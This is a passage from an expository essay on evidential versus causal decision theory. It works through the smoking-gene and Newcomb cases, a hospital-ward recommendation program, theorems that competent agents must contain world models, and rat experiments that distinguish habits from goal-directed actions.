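EUₑ(don't smoke) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

so she should give up smoking. For the causal values, suppose that half of all people have the gene, that everyone with it gets cancer and that nobody else does. Her chance of cancer is 0.5 whatever she does:

EU꜀(smoke) = 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4

EU꜀(don't smoke) = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

Smoking comes out ahead by the 1 point she gets from enjoying it, whatever the fixed chance of cancer. If she gave up, she would lose that pleasure and avoid only bad news about her genes. Most people who accept the story about the gene agree that giving up would be pointless, which seems to show that the evidential formula leaves out something a good chooser needs.

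### The tickle reply

Ellery Eells replied in the early 1980s that a self-aware smoker would not face this problem. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, she can notice whether she has the craving before she decides. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the craving.

In an example population of 1,600 people, half have the gene. The craving affects seven in eight people with the gene and one in eight without it. Nine in ten people with the craving smoke, as does one in ten of those without it.

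| | Smokers | of whom get cancer | Non-smokers | of whom get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving (800) | 720 | 630 (87.5%) | 80 | 70 (87.5%) |
| No craving (800) | 80 | 10 (12.5%) | 720 | 90 (12.5%) |
| All (1,600) | 800 | 640 (80%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |

Someone who feels the craving belongs in the top row, where smokers and non-smokers have the same cancer rate, rather than the bottom row, which has the rates that made smoking look bad. Her evidential values are −7.75 for smoking and −8.75 for not smoking. For someone without the craving, they are −0.25 and −1.25. In both cases the value of smoking is 1 point higher, as it is on the causal formula, and the chooser used only conditional probabilities.

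The reply works only if the gene affects smoking solely through the craving. Suppose the gene also weakens people's resolve in a way they can't feel, so that among those with the craving, 95% of carriers smoke but only half of non-carriers do. Of the people with the craving, 93% of smokers and 41% of non-smokers would then get cancer. Giving up would again score higher on the evidential formula, at −4.1 compared with −8.3 for smoking.

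The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections of this kind. David Lewis and John Pollock object that some people don't know their own desires or don't choose according to them, and a theory of rational choice should give these people good advice too. Paul Horwich adds that someone can know her desires without knowing how they lead to her choice, so she can still learn something new from the choice. Eells answered with a version of his defence in which the chooser keeps updating her beliefs as she deliberates. Howard Sobel argued that this doesn't cover every case, and that even where it yields the right act, it does so for the wrong reason. Eells's original defence also assumed that the effects of a common cause are no longer correlated once that cause is known. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober defend the evidential theory without that assumption.

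The reply is hardest to defend in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A transparent box holds £1,000. A closed box holds £1,000,000 if a very good predictor foresaw yesterday that you would take only the closed box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. If you are 95% confident in the prediction, the evidential formula values taking one box at £950,000 and taking both at £51,000. On the causal formula, taking both is better by £1,000 whatever the closed box holds. A chooser who knew everything the predictor had relied on would learn nothing more about the closed box from her own choice, so the two formulas would agree. But in his 2023 work on reconciling them, Simon Huttegger accepts that they may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does.

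Philosophers have not settled the case in more than fifty years. Defenders of the evidential theory point out that people who take one box end up richer. Defenders of the causal theory reply that business-class passengers are richer too, but buying the ticket didn't make them rich. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that comparing winnings proves little, since for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some cases. He also describes a series of choices in which the evidential chooser predictably does worse.

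The causal formula has its own difficulties. In a story called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will wait for him there. The more the man leans towards Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa, so the causal formula never settles on an answer.

The dispute matters less in the ward example than it may seem, because applying evidential theory carefully doesn't lead to the program's original mistake. Someone who does so needs the probability of recovery given that she herself treats the patient, which is 0.70 if she can't see severity. But to get that number, she has to know that severity influenced the doctors' choices and doesn't influence hers.

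Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, makes this point about evidential theories generally. Sophisticated versions get the right answers by holding fixed whatever confounds the act with the outcome, as a causal theorist would. If defenders of evidential theories may justify their probabilities however they like, the difference between evidential and causal theories disappears. Vassend also argues that the method fails in some ordinary situations, where the best option will not influence the outcome. Even outside those situations, a chooser with only the ward's records needs causal information from another source, whichever formula she uses.

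### Learning from one's own actions

She could also get the information by acting. Suppose the ward program starts with empty records and tosses the coin itself for each new patient. Its recovery rates approach 0.70 with treatment and 0.55 without, just as they would if the doctors tossed the coin. After 100 patients in each group, the chance that the rates are in the wrong order is between 1% and 2%. The program can then stop tossing the coin, extrapolate as before, and recommend the better option.

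Cartwright's formula explains why this works. If the strategy isn't correlated with any other cause of the goal, then P(K | S) = P(K), and the sum reduces to the conditional probability P(G | S), so the evidential and causal formulas give the same values. Two stored averages are therefore enough, as they were for the bandit algorithm, and the program doesn't have to know what the other causes are, or that there are any.

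While the program assigns treatment by coin toss, fewer patients recover (62.5%) than if everyone received the treatment (70%). Random assignment also works only if the coin toss determines who gets treated. Suppose the doctors overrule the program whenever the coin toss would leave a severely ill patient untreated, and the records show what each patient actually received. Out of 1,000 patients, the treated group contains 250 mild and 500 severe cases, and 63% of them recover. The untreated group contains 250 mild cases, and 80% recover. The program would mistakenly recommend withholding the treatment, and it couldn't detect the mistake from these two averages.

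For a mathematical result about what successful agents must have learned, Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, correspondingly assumes that choosing an action is at least approximately an intervention. Nayebi needs this assumption to interpret what the agent has learned as the effects of its actions, and any departure from it adds to the possible error. On the ward, somebody has to make sure the assumption holds. The program needs no causal beliefs, but the person who designed the coin toss and told the doctors not to interfere had some.

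### When the treatment stops working for some patients

Two averages are also a poor basis for responding to new information. Suppose the severe form of the disease changes so that only 0.1 of treated severe cases recover instead of 0.5, while the other rates stay the same. Treating everyone now gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, which is worse than the 0.55 for treating nobody.

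Suppose the program ended its trial after 500 patients in each group, has treated everyone since, and the change comes just after the trial. Treated patients now recover at a rate of 0.50, but the 500 earlier ones keep the average high. It will not fall below 0.55 until about 1,500 more patients have received the treatment, which will have kept about 75 of them from recovering. If the program counted only its latest 200 treated patients, it would stop giving the treatment after about 150 more. But an average over fewer patients varies more by chance, so the program would also be more likely to abandon a treatment that still worked.

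A second program stores the share of severe cases and the recovery rates for mild and severe patients with and without treatment. A laboratory reports that the treatment has become dangerous in severe cases and supplies the new recovery rate. The program replaces the old rate of 0.5 with 0.1, repeats the calculation and changes its recommendation before the next patient arrives. If it also receives each patient's severity, it can raise the overall recovery rate further, to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, by treating only the mild cases. The first program can't use the laboratory's report because it has no separate figure for severe cases to correct.

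The second program did only arithmetic with conditional probabilities, as a defender of Jeffrey could reply, but it also had to assume that the other numbers stayed the same when it changed one of them. If the news had been that a nearby hospital was closing its emergency department, the program would have needed to correct the share of severe cases, but perhaps not the recovery rates. A causal model specifies which numbers a given change affects. A table of conditional probabilities doesn't, although somebody could add that information as further probabilities about what happens after each kind of news.

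### Whether probability can do all the work

Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni, Benjamin Levinstein and Bruce Rushing take up a general version of this reply in a 2026 manuscript, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation*. Nayebi describes it as exploring how to reduce reasoning about interventions to probabilistic reasoning over a richer set of variables. Bareinboim and colleagues concluded from their causal hierarchy theorem that causal claims cannot be reduced to probabilistic ones. Mohseni (2025) disputes this conclusion in the abstract of a talk, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*. The abstract presents a general reduction of claims about interventions, within the same kind of causal model.

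It also offers a representation theorem in the style of Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti showed that anyone who thinks the order of a series of observations makes no difference must reason as if a fixed but unknown chance governed them. Talk of an objective chance can then be a convenient way to describe a pattern in that person's beliefs. A similar theorem for causation would let us treat causal models the same way.

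An earlier paper, *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021), shows how part of such a reduction can work. It gives a method for translating the question of whether a set of causal claims is consistent into the same question about purely probabilistic claims. The translation uses complete descriptions, which state what value every variable would take under every possible intervention. A simplified description of a patient on the ward would state whether she would recover with the treatment and whether she would recover without it, which gives four kinds of patient. Once we have a probability for each kind, we can add the relevant ones to find the effect of treating everyone.

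The descriptions now contain the causal information. "Would recover if treated" is a claim about an intervention, and the first ward's records don't determine how many patients it is true of. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* proves that the hierarchy theorem holds even when the time order of all the variables is known, so adding dates to the records would not be enough in general. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) also notes that, on Pearl's definition, a network of probabilities counts as causal only relative to a specified set of intervention results, although the paper's title favours the reduction.

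So a reduction of this kind can support Jeffrey's view that a chooser may need no special reasoning beyond probability. But it doesn't show that a program can choose well by extrapolating from whatever variables its records contain.

### Habit and the experience of acting

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we never observe one event making another happen. He thought that after repeatedly seeing one kind of event follow another, we expect the second out of habit when we see the first, and we mistake this feeling of expectation for a connection in the world. If he was right, the contrast between causal reasoning and pattern extrapolation looks much weaker, because human causal beliefs also come from extrapolation.

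This view shaped philosophy for a long time. Looking back on her insurance letter, Cartwright recalls that when she began her career, the only causation a philosopher could believe in was correlation, "just special correlations, ones with bells on". Her argument implies that a Humean must still explain what makes some correlations special, since the correlation between having a TIAA policy and living longer is regular enough to form a habit of expectation. Hume did list rules for telling causes from things that merely accompany an effect. Someone who follows such rules does more than extend the patterns she observes, even if she learned the rules from repeated experience.

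Hume's doubts don't favour the extrapolating program either. Norton explains in *The Metaphysics of Causation* that Hume doubted our knowledge of causal connections because he doubted the inductive inferences behind it. Predicting the next patient's recovery from past recovery rates is also an inductive inference, so his doubt applies to it as well. One person may have formed a habit of expecting recovery when she sees a patient treated, and another when she gives the treatment herself. The second habit is a better guide to action, and neither requires a theory of causation. Danks and Glymour (2007) remark that even rats seem to draw different conclusions from watching than from intervening.

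Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave the experience of acting a much larger role in their 1993 paper *Causation as a Secondary Quality*. They proposed that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They compared causes with colours. We can explain "red" by how things look to people in normal conditions, and a child learns how red looks by seeing red things. Similarly, they argued, we all know from childhood what it is to achieve one thing by doing another, and we get the idea of a cause from this experience.

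Critics object that "bringing about" is already a causal notion, so the definition is circular. Menzies and Price answer that we learn this notion directly by acting, without a definition, as we learn what red looks like. Another objection is that many causes are beyond anyone's control, such as the movements of the earth's crust that produce an earthquake. They reply that we extend the idea to events that resemble, in the relevant respects, ones that an agent could control. This reply is less convincing, because it is hard to say which resemblances matter without relying on knowledge of causes.

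If they are right that the idea of causation comes from acting, it would be a mistake to require a grasp of causation before counting something as an agent. The ward program that tosses a coin has some of the right experience, because it acts and records what follows. But it can't apply what it learns to anything it doesn't control. Nobody can assign patients to be mildly or severely ill, so a program that has learned only from its own treatments can't represent that severity also affects recovery.

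## What has been proved about success in changing conditions

A program may not need to know that severity affects recovery. On the first ward, the treatment helps mild and severe cases alike, so a program that always recommends it makes the best choice whatever the mix of patients, even in an epidemic that makes every case severe.

The program needs more information when the best choice depends on conditions. Suppose again that the severe form of the disease has changed, so that treatment lowers the recovery rate by 0.2 in severe cases and still raises it by 0.1 in mild ones. If the program can't distinguish severe cases from mild ones, it should recommend treatment only when fewer than a third of cases are severe. It must then account correctly for anything that changes that share, such as a vaccination campaign. Richens and Everitt asked what a system must have learned if it responds well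 to every change of this kind.

### Coping with every change

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a set of variables that influence one another. The agent sees some or none of these variables and makes one decision. Its utility, a number that measures how good the result is, depends on the decision and some of the variables.

The proof covers changes called "local interventions". A local intervention replaces each value of a variable with another, following a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. For example, it could make every patient severely ill, or swap mild for severe. The proof also covers mixtures, which apply one intervention with some probability and a different one otherwise. Because the rule ignores the other variables, we can describe these changes without assuming which variables affect which.

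The agent is told what has changed and must choose well immediately, without trying anything out in the new conditions. In practice, changes often come unannounced, which makes the task harder. Any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one.

The theorem applies only if no single decision is best in all circumstances, which excludes the first ward. It also requires that the decision not affect the variables on which its utility depends. Reading an X-ray meets this second condition because the reading doesn't change the patient's bones. Steering a car doesn't meet it, since steering changes where the car is. The changed ward meets it if we define utility as a patient's chance of recovery given her severity and treatment, because the treatment doesn't alter how ill she was to begin with.

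Richens and Everitt proved that, under these assumptions, the best policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal model of everything that influences the utility. Anyone who knew the policies and the utility function could work out which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. This holds for almost all environments, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is an environment where a variable changes only how widely another varies, without changing the average utility of any decision, so it has no effect on the agent's choices.

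Other researchers had already shown the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to calculate the best policy after any such change. The policies and the model therefore contain the same information about the environment.

### Where the recommendation switches

The proof recovers the model by asking the agent for decisions under carefully chosen mixtures of changes. Suppose that on the changed ward, 20% of patients would be severely ill if the hospital vaccinated everyone, and 50% if it vaccinated no one. A program always makes the best recommendation when told which intervention has taken place. An observer knows the recovery rates but not whether vaccination has any effect.

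The observer first asks what the program would recommend if the hospital vaccinated everyone. It recommends treatment, which has an advantage of 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If every patient were severely ill, it would recommend withholding, because treatment is then worse by 0.2. The observer next asks about mixtures in which each patient gets the vaccine with probability q and otherwise becomes severely ill. The advantage of treating is now

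0.04q − 0.2(1 − q)

which is zero at q = 5/6. The program recommends withholding below that point and treating above it.

The observer doesn't know that the advantage is 0.04, but can find the switching point by trying many values of q. That point is q = 5/6, so the advantage A must satisfy (5/6)A = (1/6) × 0.2, which gives A = 0.04. A also equals 0.1(1 − s) − 0.2s, where s is the share of severe cases, so s = 0.2.

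If the hospital vaccinated no one, the program would recommend withholding. The observer therefore mixes that case with one in which every patient is mildly ill, finds the switch at q = 2/3, and calculates a share of 0.5. The two shares differ, so vaccination must affect severity. The observer learns this without seeing any patients or looking inside the program. For longer chains of causes, the proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works backwards, using the same method at each link.

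An imperfect program may switch slightly early or late. If its regret is at most 0.01, or one percentage point of recovery, the first switch can fall anywhere between q = 0.79 and q = 0.875, so the observer's estimate of the share of severe cases lies between 0.16 and 0.24. Halving the regret narrows that range to 0.18 to 0.22. Richens and Everitt proved that, for small regret, the error in the recovered model grows linearly with regret in this way. The observer misses weak effects first. With a regret of 0.01, for example, it couldn't detect a vaccine that reduced the share of severe cases from 0.50 to 0.48.

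The theorem also implies that if the training data don't determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes. Without further assumptions, we can't tell from records of vaccination and severity whether the vaccine prevents severe illness or healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated. The two explanations may call for different recommendations after a vaccination campaign. Learning to cope with changes therefore involves causal discovery, even when nobody has set that as the task.

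The required changes must cover every variable that influences the utility, including those the agent never sees. Richens and Everitt expected that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal part of the causal model. They also expected the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended it to sequences of such decisions.

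### Many goals in one unchanging world

An agent may also have to pursue many different goals in a world that stays the same. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to it, without any internal representation. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on what an agent can do this way.

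The agent always sees which of a finite number of states it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

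Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Together these estimates make up a world model, and their error shrinks as the goals get longer. Even an agent with a high failure rate must therefore have accurate information about its world if that rate holds for long enough goals.

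The proof again involves finding a switch, this time between two bets. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a stiff door succeeds with probability 0.7, and the robot has to go back and try ten times. It can achieve its goal either by pressing a left-hand button first and then succeeding at most k times, or by pressing a right-hand button first and then succeeding more than k times, so the first press commits it to one bet.

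| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A robot that bets well changes buttons at k = 7. The estimate is (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65, which is off by 0.05. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because each attempt takes two steps and the button press adds one. At that depth, a perfect agent's error is at most 0.145 by the formula. With 1,000 attempts, this limit falls to about 0.015. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could change buttons at k = 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

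Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the test on simulated agents in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps. At the greatest depth tested, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents with the shortest training and 0.031 for those with the longest. The test worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. However, the researchers had built each agent to plan with an explicit world model, which the test didn't have access to. The experiment therefore shows that the test can find an existing model, but not that agents built without one acquire it.

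It is also a strong assumption that one failure rate holds for every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose choice depends only on the current state and the goal. They proved that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some long enough goal on which it does worse. They therefore test each transition separately, which can show, for example, that an agent knows about doors but not about stairs.

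The test compares "exactly r successes" with "exactly r + 1". For the stiff door it gives an estimate of 7.5/11, or 0.68, which is closer to the true probability than 0.65. But the procedure checks its result against the true probability, so the tester must already know the part of the world the agent is being tested on.

### Looking one step ahead

The necessity result doesn't extend to myopic agents, which optimise only for the immediate result of an action. If two buttons ring a bell with the same probability, an agent trying to ring it chooses optimally whichever button it presses, whether that probability is 0, 1 or anything between. Richens and colleagues generalise this example to prove that an optimal myopic agent's policy places no limits on any single transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, not how good it is.

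This doesn't mean that the policy contains no information. If one button works better than the other, an optimal agent's choice reveals which. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much an observer learns from a policy that is best for a single fixed reward collected over time. If the observer starts out treating all possible environments as equally likely, the answer is exactly

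n log₂ m bits

for n states and m actions. (Here n counts states, where earlier it was the depth of a goal.) There are mⁿ possible policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of the environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent with one fixed goal can therefore be perfect with only a small part of a world model.

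The ward program is myopic, since it makes one recommendation that leads to one outcome. As long as the ward and its goal stay the same, the program needs to store only the word "treat". The agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem also make just one decision, but they need a causal model because the conditions under which they make it can vary so widely.

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed conditions than with new goals. Suppose a patient's temperature and heart rate change together from one hour to the next. An agent can predict both from the patient's present state and the chosen action without knowing whether temperature affects heart rate or the other way round. These predictions are enough for any goal if conditions stay the same. But if somebody cools the patient with ice, the agent needs to know whether her heart rate will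 fall too.

### Random choices, hidden states and memory

The two theorems make strong assumptions about competence, and the 2025 result also requires an agent that never chooses at random and sees the whole state of its world. Nayebi relaxes these requirements. His agents can choose at random, and their regret only has to be low on average over a specified set of bets.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and an agent makes the wrong bet with probability w. Its chance of winning is 0.8 − 0.6w, which falls short of the best possible chance by a fraction of 0.75w. If the agent falls short by 5% on average over bets like this, it makes the wrong bet about 7% of the time. When the odds are close to even, a wrong bet barely lowers the chance of winning, so low regret shows little about what the agent knows.

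Nayebi proved that when an agent fully observes its world, low average regret on the either-or bets again makes the transition probabilities approximately recoverable. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, these probabilities are answers at the second of Pearl's three levels, intervention. Counterfactual answers can't be recovered in general, even if the agent is perfect. For example, the same trial results fitted two very different chances that treatment would have saved a severely ill patient who didn't recover without it. An agent choosing treatments for future patients would do equally well with the same policy whichever chance was correct, so its policy can't show which one is. The interventional answers determine the counterfactual ones only when the outcome of every action is certain.

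Another problem arises when part of the agent's situation is hidden from it. A simple bet on whether an event will happen reveals which outcome the agent should consider more likely, but not how likely, because the agent would make the same bet at 60% and at 90%. Nayebi instead offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a 65% lottery but not to a 75% lottery, its choices reveal that the event's probability is about 70%.

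Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the either-or goals. His proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chooses its bets by tossing a coin always gets at least half the best possible chance of success. The proof covers worlds that the agent sees only in part, even those where every state looks the same.

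Cifuentes explains how that last case, which sounds paradoxical, arises. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. The agent also isn't penalized for taking a long time, so after its first choice it can wander at random until it has made all its attempts. It only needs to know which bet has the better odds. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, an agent in a world where everything looked the same wouldn't need to know anything. The proof therefore extends the theorem to hidden states by giving the agent goals that few people would set in practice.

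Work on memory comes closer to the situation of a doctor who doesn't know which disease is spreading. Suppose patients with one strain should be treated and patients with another should not, but they look the same on arrival and the program isn't told which strain is present. Yamin and colleagues proved that in cases like this, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under both strains must have different memories under each when it faces the same decision. If its memories were the same, its choices would be too, and it would often be wrong under one strain or the other. But it doesn't need to distinguish strains whose differences never affect the best treatment.

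Nayebi calculates how much forgetting reduces an agent's success. Suppose two patients look identical today, but their histories give one an 80% chance of recovery and the other a 20% chance. An agent that can't tell them apart must bet the same way on both, so its average chance of winning falls at least 37.5% short of the best possible.

In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues show that someone could also decode the effects of the agent's actions from its memory if the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of test goals. Those goals concern what happens immediately after each action, so this assumption already includes much of the conclusion. The first theorem assumes only good performance, so it is more informative about what an agent needs.

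### A lookup table with the right answers

All the recovery theorems rely on what an agent would do in various circumstances, not on how it decides. One objection is that a lookup table could meet their conditions. Suppose somebody with a causal model of the changed ward calculated the best recommendation for every mixture of changes, on a fine enough grid to keep regret low, and stored the answers in a list. An observer could recover the model from the list as before, but a program using the list would only be looking up entries, and we would hardly say that it understood vaccination.

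One reply is that such a table would be impractically large. In an environment with ten binary variables, a local intervention can leave each variable alone, set it to either value or swap its values. That gives 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million, not counting mixtures. A causal model of the same environment needs at most 40 probabilities if each variable has no more than two direct causes. So a system with limited storage that handled every combination correctly would almost certainly be calculating its answers from something more compact than a table.

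This reply is persuasive for agents with very broad competence, but weaker for an agent that has only passed the tests. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the either-or test with ten attempts involves about 20,000 bets. A table could easily store the right answer to each bet, along with directions for getting from any state to any other. An agent using that table would pass every test but might fail at the next unfamiliar goal. The size argument also rules out only an explicit list. A system could still get the right answers from a collection of shortcuts, without containing anything like a causal diagram.

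Another reply is that whoever filled in the table needed a causal model, or enough experiments to do without one. The table is then similar to the thermostat in Kenton and colleagues' account of agents, which counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. The theorems show that a competent policy must contain information about the environment, but they don't show whether the system worked it out or somebody else supplied it.

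Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent can be said to know. To find out whether a system uses such a model, researchers have to change something inside the system and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

The recovered model also need not match what the agent believes. In the theorem, it matches the real environment because the agent actually succeeds there. Older results in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, start from choices that satisfy certain rules of consistency and assign the chooser beliefs that would make sense of them. These beliefs can be entirely false. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can also recover an agent's own world model, whether or not it is accurate, if we assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible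 by that model's standards.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. According to Richens and Everitt, the theorem establishes only that there is a best regulator whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. People often cite it as proof that anything able to control its surroundings must represent them.

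A fixed function can be trivial. The best policy on the first ward, "always treat", is technically a function of the patient's state, but it gives the same answer for every state, so nobody could use it to predict how many patients will recover. Richens and colleagues also don't accept that a policy without randomness is meaningful evidence of a world model.

The newer theorems exclude this case in different ways. Richens and Everitt assume that no single decision is always best. Richens and colleagues require success on goals with several steps. In his results on partly hidden worlds, Nayebi requires a set of bets with enough clear cases on each side that an agent which always gave the same answer would do badly. In all three, the agent needs a model because it has to handle a variety of situations, and control alone wouldn't require one.

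### Competence without a causal model

These theorems are about competence, and none of them defines an agent. The re-ranking ward program adapts to results and meets several of the definitions of an agent, but it couldn't use news of a vaccination campaign, so it falls far short of what Richens and Everitt require. Their theorem implies that a system without a causal model will do badly after some change, but not that this change will ever happen or that the system isn't an agent.

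A system that extrapolates in a stable world can therefore do without a great deal of causal information. With coin-toss records, the ward program doesn't need information about what makes some patients sicker than others, why the treatment works, or how many would recover under a policy that nobody is considering. It only has to rank its options correctly, provided the ward stays much the same.

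The program can also succeed after some changes if it can relearn, but some patients will receive the wrong treatment before its averages reflect the new conditions. Richens and Everitt deliberately exclude relearning by studying agents that must adapt without retraining.

Whether a system can safely learn by trial and error depends on how much harm its mistakes do. A website testing two headlines loses only a few clicks, but Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have faced tasks where a failed first attempt could mean death. An animal that has to succeed at many such tasks the first time can't rely on trial and error, and their theorem implies that it must already have the information that makes up a world model.

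## How experiments separate habit from goal-directed action in animals and people

Psychologists can test what an animal knows about its own actions by changing something and recording what it does next, before it can learn from the new results. In most of these experiments, a rat presses a lever for food. The rat may be acting toward a goal, pressing because it wants the food and knows that pressing produces it, or it may press out of habit, because the sight of the lever triggers the movement. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives a human parallel. Someone who switches on a light to read has a goal, but someone who flicks the switch out of habit whenever she enters a dark room may keep doing so after the switch has broken.

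### Knowing what an action does and wanting the result

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for goal-directed action. The action has to depend on the animal's knowledge that the action produces an outcome, and on how much the animal wants that outcome at the time. These criteria let an experimenter check whether an animal fits the belief-and-desire account of agency, even though the animal can't explain itself.

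Behaviour can look sensible without being goal-directed. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) point out in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so even behaviour that involves no beliefs will look rational there. They recommend testing animals where actions have unusual effects. In one of their examples, a pigeon had learned that a small light came before food, so it pecked at the light. The experimenter then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died out because the light no longer signalled food. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A pigeon that knew pecking cancelled the food would have continued to leave the light alone.

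### Making the food unpleasant

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on the current value of its result. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used it with hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind, until they refused it. This was the kind they had worked for in the experimental group and the free kind in the control group. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

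The experimental group pressed less than the control group. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike one food, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats had also never received a pellet they disliked after pressing the lever. To press less, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had learned later about the food. Perez and Dickinson (2019) explain in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* that experimenters withhold the pellets during the test because the rats could otherwise have learned to stop when a press produced a disgusting pellet.

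Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice, once with the two foods on separate days and once with the foods alternating within each session, and got the same result both times. Further tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

Other researchers have since found the effect in monkeys and people. Researchers can also devalue a food without causing illness, by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one flavour of a liquid food for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training then pressed less if they had drunk the flavour they had previously worked for.

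An animal that keeps pressing a lever may still be acting for a goal. Heyes and Dickinson warn that an experimenter might make hungry rats thirsty to change how much they want a sugar solution, yet see no change in their behaviour. Rats adjust only if they have already tried both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, becoming thirsty doesn't change their desire for the solution.

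### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation tests whether the animal knows that its action makes a difference. Suppose that in any given second, a rat has a 5% chance of a pellet if it presses and no chance if it doesn't. The experimenter then starts to deliver free pellets, so that a second without a press also has a 5% chance. Food follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer helps:

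P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

In 1980, Lynn Hammond found that thirsty rats pressed a lever for water less often once free water was as likely as earned water. A rat that kept track only of how often water followed a press would have kept pressing as before.

Free food could also reduce pressing simply because a rat can't press while it is eating. Experimenters can check this by training the rat on two actions that earn different foods, then giving away only one of the foods. If the rat mainly gives up the action that earned that food, time spent eating doesn't explain the change.

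In a more extreme version, called an omission schedule, pressing prevents or delays the food. Nelson reports that rats can learn to press much less on this schedule, unlike the pigeon, which kept going back to pecking.

The formula above compares two conditional probabilities. The ward program made the same kind of comparison when it went wrong, but the comparison is less likely to mislead a rat because the rat itself decides when to press.

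### How training produces habits

Rats sometimes fail the devaluation test after little training. Nelson describes a 1980 experiment in which Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets over five days, then gave them an aversion to the pellets. In a test where pressing produced no food, they pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less, so the aversion was real but hadn't affected their behaviour in the test.

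The usual account is that lever pressing starts out goal-directed and becomes a habit with long practice. Nelson compared moderate and extensive training and found that habits developed as rats settled into a steady rate of pressing. Changing the size of the reward, or how the rats earned it, could make well-practised pressing sensitive to the food's value again.

Whether pressing becomes a habit also depends on how presses earn food. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing a pellet, so twice as many presses earn twice as many pellets. On an interval schedule, the next pellet becomes available only after some time has passed. If that takes a minute on average, doubling the rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute raises earnings only from about 0.95 to 0.98 pellets a minute. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1983 experiment that gave rats on the two schedules the same chance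 of food per press. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio group but not in the interval group. The result was the same when the experimenters instead matched how often food arrived.

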